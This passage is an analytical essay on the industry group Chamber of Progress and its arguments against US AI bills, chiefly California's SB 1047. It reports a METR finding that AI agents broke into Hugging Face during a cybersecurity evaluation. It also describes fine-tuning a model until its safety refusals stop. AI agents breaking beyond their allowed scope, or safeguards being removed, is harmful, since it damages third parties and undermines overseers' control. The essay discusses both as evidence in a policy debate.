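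Hawley answered that his bill would make "these huge companies" liable "like any other company" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*). Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill did not pass. The courts have since been moving in Hawley's direction even without the bill. Fortune (2025) quoted an expert who thought the protections "almost certainly" do not extend to AI-generated content, although no court had settled the matter. Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen, lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, reviewed recent cases in "Section 230 in an AI World" (2026) and found judges becoming more reluctant to dismiss claims about generative AI early on Section 230 grounds. Companies will have to defend more of these cases on the facts, though they may still win.

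### Discrimination by algorithm

Colorado's SB 205 aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as who gets a job or a home. In the *CO SB 205 Veto Letter* (2024), Marshall, who handled the central states for Chamber of Progress, asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill. He wrote that its disclosure rules would expose business secrets and discourage smaller companies from experimenting. He also objected to singling out AI when people discriminate offline too. He wanted the state to strengthen its existing laws on discrimination, fair housing and equal pay instead.

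Marshall added that it isn't always possible to tell whether an AI system's bias came from, say, the training data or the person who approves the system's decision. He meant this as an argument against regulating AI separately, but it also casts doubt on his alternative, ordinary discrimination law. If specialists can't always trace the bias, a rejected job applicant has little hope of proving it, and may not even know that software was involved. Disclosures and assessments are one way to learn whether software was used and whether it was biased.

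Polis signed the bill a week later, and the group then tried to change the law. In *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, a letter to the state's AI task force, Marshall asked for a later start date and separate rules for each sector. He said the long list of exceptions to the law's definition of AI showed how hard it was to define AI without covering all consumer software. Consumer and labor groups were pressing the task force to close loopholes and cover more companies instead. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026, which gave the industry some of the delay it wanted.

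January made much the same argument against Maryland's HB 1331 in March 2025. The bill required developers to assess their systems every year and after every substantial revision. She argued that its definition of AI would cover most consumer software written in the state. The definition is broad, and it would probably cover a spam filter or a shopping site's recommendations. But it requires a system to use a model to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which an ordinary word processor or calculator does not do.

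The group has since moved on to chatbots. Chamber of Progress' *Oppose HB 1250* (2026) told Maryland legislators that broad new rules could limit access to tools people use for education and everyday tasks.

### Copyright and training data

Adam Eisgrau, Senior Director of AI, Creativity, and Copyright Policy, handles copyright for the group. In November 2024, senators introduced the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright holders see an AI developer's training records to find out whether it had used their work. Eisgrau responded in Chamber of Progress' *TRAIN Act Could Derail AI Innovation* (2024) that dozens of courts were already considering whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses without permission. If it is, developers don't need consent, and Congress would be regulating what he said "may prove perfectly legal conduct".

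It is reasonable to wait for the courts to decide whether training is legal. But the bill was about records, and an author who can't find out whether a company copied her book will struggle to bring the case that would settle that question.

Publishers also dispute the claim of fair use. *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for Big Tech* (2025), from their trade group Digital Content Next, argues that recent lawsuits are about what the models produce as well as what they were trained on. The publishers think fair use is no longer an obvious defence if a model's output reproduces an article or replaces it for readers.

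The results so far are mixed. Meta won a ruling in June 2025, while Anthropic agreed that September to pay authors at least $1.5 billion, according to PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI-trained content*. The Anthropic plaintiffs had accused the company of using pirated copies of their books, so the settlement is weaker evidence about training on books that a company has bought. In January 2026 two House members, one from each party, introduced H.R. 7209, which Sheppard Mullin's *New House Bill On AI Transparency Aims To Pull Back The Curtain* (2026) describes as another attempt to open up AI training data.

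## What did he argue against state AI safety bills, and how have the arguments fared?

O'Boyle's fullest known statement on AI safety law is a three-page letter he wrote for Chamber of Progress to the California Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March 2024. The letter opposed SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced a month earlier. Wiener and his colleagues rewrote much of the bill over the next six months, so some of O'Boyle's objections apply only to the first version.

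### What the bill required

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any others likely to perform about as well. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill as amended on 20 March, Wiener thought the largest models so far had used about a tenth of that much computing.

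The bill was meant to prevent disasters. A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of these harms, and the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
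- other threats of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, while allowing for a safety margin and for changes people might make to the model after training.

A developer that could do this would certify it to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it would have to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the model after training. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remained. Under the March version, fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30 percent for later violations.

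The duties before training did not apply to derivative models. A derivative model was a modified or unmodified copy of an existing model, or an existing model combined with other software.

### Should the law regulate users or developers?

O'Boyle wrote that SB 1047 should have dealt with "problematic users, or even problematic applications" rather than regulating the developers of frontier models. This is sensible for most crimes, since if someone uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter, the police should look for the fraudster.

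It works less well for the harms the bill lists. Punishment after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for the victims, and people willing to carry one out may not care much about the law. When a model acts on its own, there may be no guilty user to punish. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, told legislators that sufficiently capable systems should be "properly tested and subject to appropriate safety measures". The Senate committee also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which said regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms.

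The bill had some provisions about users. It would have required cloud computing companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have required developers to make it possible, as far as was reasonable, to trace a serious harm to the user responsible. But its main duties fell on developers in every version, so no amendment met this objection.

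### Can a developer rule out harm before training?

O'Boyle argued that a positive safety determination appeared "effectively impossible" because a developer can't know what a model will be able to do before it exists. The committee's staff agreed that most developers probably couldn't make one before training, but pointed out that the bill didn't require it. Developers only had to decide whether they could, and if not, they could still train the model with safeguards in place.

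O'Boyle was right that the test was very hard to pass, but he was wrong to treat passing it as a condition of training. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made the same mistake and complained of a "catch-22". The exemption's earlier name probably contributed to the mistake. A later April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the much clearer name "limited duty exemption". In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed dropping the exemption.

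Chamber of Progress went further than O'Boyle's letter in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page that doesn't name him as its author. The group warned that developers who failed to imagine every bad outcome could face perjury charges and up to four years in prison. The bill did mention perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying under oath, not making a bad forecast. The California Legislature's 8 April text also protected developers who made a good-faith mistake, reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls it misleading to claim that developers could be jailed for other people's misuse of their products.

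Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener also let developers wait until just before deployment to record their specific tests, because it might not be possible to name them before training. That explanation came close to conceding O'Boyle's point. Another amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. These changes met most of this objection.

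### Who answers for a model that someone else has changed?

The only clause O'Boyle quoted in full concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Under that clause, a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about making a dangerous virus, so it looks safe when testers ask them. The developer then brings in virologists, who fine-tune the model on examples of helpful answers until it stops refusing. If its answers would now make an attack significantly easier, that counts under the clause as a capability of the original model, and the developer can't make a positive safety determination.

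The developer would have to describe in its safety protocol how its tests included this kind of expert fine-tuning, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have to protect the model and take reasonable steps against misuse. It would not have to scrap the model, and would have to hold it back only if an unreasonable risk remained after these steps.

The clause served the supporters' aim of learning what a model could do if someone misused it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. The bill's definition of changes after training included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". Such removal matters most when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, or when someone steals it. Tests run with the safeguards in place would reveal little about what a person could do with the model after removing them.

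O'Boyle called the clause "third-party, after-the-fact liability" and thought that it alone could stop the development of covered models. He suspected that this was the bill's real aim. He misread the clause, which was about experts testing a model, not criminals using it. But he had identified a real problem, because an expert can add knowledge that a model lacked, and a test like this could then hold the original developer responsible for it. Other parts of the bill also required developers to take reasonable precautions against dangerous uses of derivative models.

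Chamber of Progress' page illustrates the worry with a story by Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. A skilled hacker who speaks broken English asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email, then uses the email to steal passwords from a water treatment plant. Ball thought the developer might be investigated for perjury. This seems unlikely even under the original bill, since the attack would need to cause $500 million of damage and be significantly harder without the model, and the hacker could have asked a friend to correct his English instead.

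The bill still contained the fine-tuning clause in April, a month after the letter. The August amendments then limited developers' responsibility to harms they had caused or "materially enabled". The original developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties under the bill, but those who spent more could count as developers themselves. These changes met much of O'Boyle's objection, though original developers could still be responsible for cheap modifications of their models.

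### Did the exemptions favour incumbents?

O'Boyle also argued that exempting derivative models gave "special treatment" to the largest existing models and everything built on them. He expected that fewer newcomers would train their own models as a result, leaving the biggest companies even more powerful. The complaint was unusual for a group that Google, Amazon and Facebook had helped fund.

Wiener replied that the duties applied only to the few developers training models that cost more than $100 million, and that the vast majority of AI startups would have none. Despite the exemption, Google would have the same duties as a newcomer if it trained a new covered model from scratch. The original developer would also have to report safety incidents involving derivatives of its model, which Chamber of Progress itself listed as a burden.

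O'Boyle's argument is stronger on costs. Writing protocols and running tests takes a larger share of a small company's budget than of a big one's, and a startup could avoid most of this work by building on a big company's model. But I doubt these costs would decide whether a company that can afford a $100 million training run enters the market.

The original bill might indeed have covered smaller companies as training became cheaper, because it applied to any model that performed about as well as those above the computing threshold. By June it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and extensively fine-tuned versions of them, which largely fixed the problem.

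O'Boyle did praise one part of the bill, CalCompute, a proposed public cluster of computers that would give researchers and startups cheaper access to the computing power AI requires. He called it "commendable" and thought it would speed up innovation, but not enough to make up for the rest of the bill.

### "No basis in reality"

O'Boyle's boldest claim was that the bill forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about "machines run amok" and other nightmares with "no basis in reality". The Senate committee's staff quoted this passage and replied that it contradicted public statements by industry leaders and prominent academics. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who used to work at Google, said the risks were "very real"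 and called the bill "a very sensible approach".

These statements are good evidence that well-informed people were worried, but not that the disasters would happen. Wiener told the committee that existing models did not have hazardous capabilities, although he thought they showed warning signs. O'Boyle could fairly have written that nobody had seen such a disaster. But the bill was about larger models that did not exist yet, and METR, a nonprofit that had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had already said it was "no longer obvious" that more capable systems would be unable to cause catastrophic harm.

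In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. The incident makes it hard to maintain that "machines run amok" has no basis in reality. It also weakens O'Boyle's argument for regulating users, because the developer itself was running the agents.

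But the break-in is weak evidence on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon or how likely mass casualties are, and it doesn't prove that SB 1047 would have worked. A late text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* restricted the use of dangerous models but made an exception for training and reasonable evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated. The bill's duties on security, shutdown and testing would have been more relevant, but a developer could carry out all of them and still misjudge how well it had isolated its agents. So the incident is a good argument for giving developers some duties before they release a model, but a weaker one for the particular duties in SB 1047.

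### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 (Ghaffary, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*, 2024). The same day, Chamber of Progress announced a letter from a coalition that included NetChoice, TechFreedom, the R Street Institute and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (*Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). The coalition called the harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". "Theoretical" is easier to defend than "no basis in reality", since a harm can be theoretical and still be worth preventing. The announcement does not mention O'Boyle.

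Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024) agreed with O'Boyle that the law should pay more attention to how people use AI. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when they did basic tasks. Both men also worried about slowing innovation.

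Newsom and O'Boyle disagreed about the danger. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who said there was "no problem here to solve". He also thought the bill might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. O'Boyle hadn't made that argument, but the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had. Newsom did not mention O'Boyle's claim that the bill favoured incumbents.

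So the veto was a victory for O'Boyle's side but only partly for his reasoning, and there is no evidence that his letter influenced Newsom. Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that voluntary commitments by AI companies were unenforceable. Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose guardrails for future legislation. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had founded an AI startup and publicly opposed SB 1047, would lead the group.

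### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. According to Transformer, it would require a few very powerful companies to publish their safety policies, follow them, and publish reports on their models. Most of these companies already shared such documents, though inconsistently. The bill also revived CalCompute, the part of SB 1047 that O'Boyle had praised.

SB 53 did not make developers rule out disasters before training, a requirement O'Boyle had called impossible, but Chamber of Progress still opposed it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted the group's complaint about "sweeping restrictions". This opposition suggests that the group objected to special duties for frontier developers in general, not just to the ones in SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in September 2025 that Anthropic supported SB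 53 and that amendments had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and Brookings called it the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems.

New York's RAISE Act also placed safety duties on frontier developers. Chamber of Progress signed a letter against it, which the R Street Institute published in *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signatories wanted the state to target specific misuses of AI instead of regulating models in advance, much as O'Boyle had argued in California. The act's sponsors replied that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily accepted the European Union's code of practice for AI (Gounardes, 2025, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*).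 That is a good reply to the claim that such rules are unworkable, but companies may still object when a promise becomes a legal duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, was pleased that the act now largely matched California's law.

O'Boyle does not appear to have spoken publicly about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It's unclear whether he worked on either campaign.

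### Federal preemption of state AI laws

In 2025, Congress considered barring states and cities from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that this would have been express preemption, because the limits on state enforcement were written into the text. The attempt failed. That November, House Republican leaders were considering another moratorium, possibly as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the idea.

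O'Boyle does not appear to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 whether the federal government should preempt state AI laws, though he had asked the FCC to preempt state broadband laws a decade earlier. His letter on SB 1047 doesn't show his position either, because he objected only to what the bill required, and nearly all of his arguments would apply equally to a federal law with the same terms. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, by contrast, objected to a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules and wanted California to follow federal guidance.
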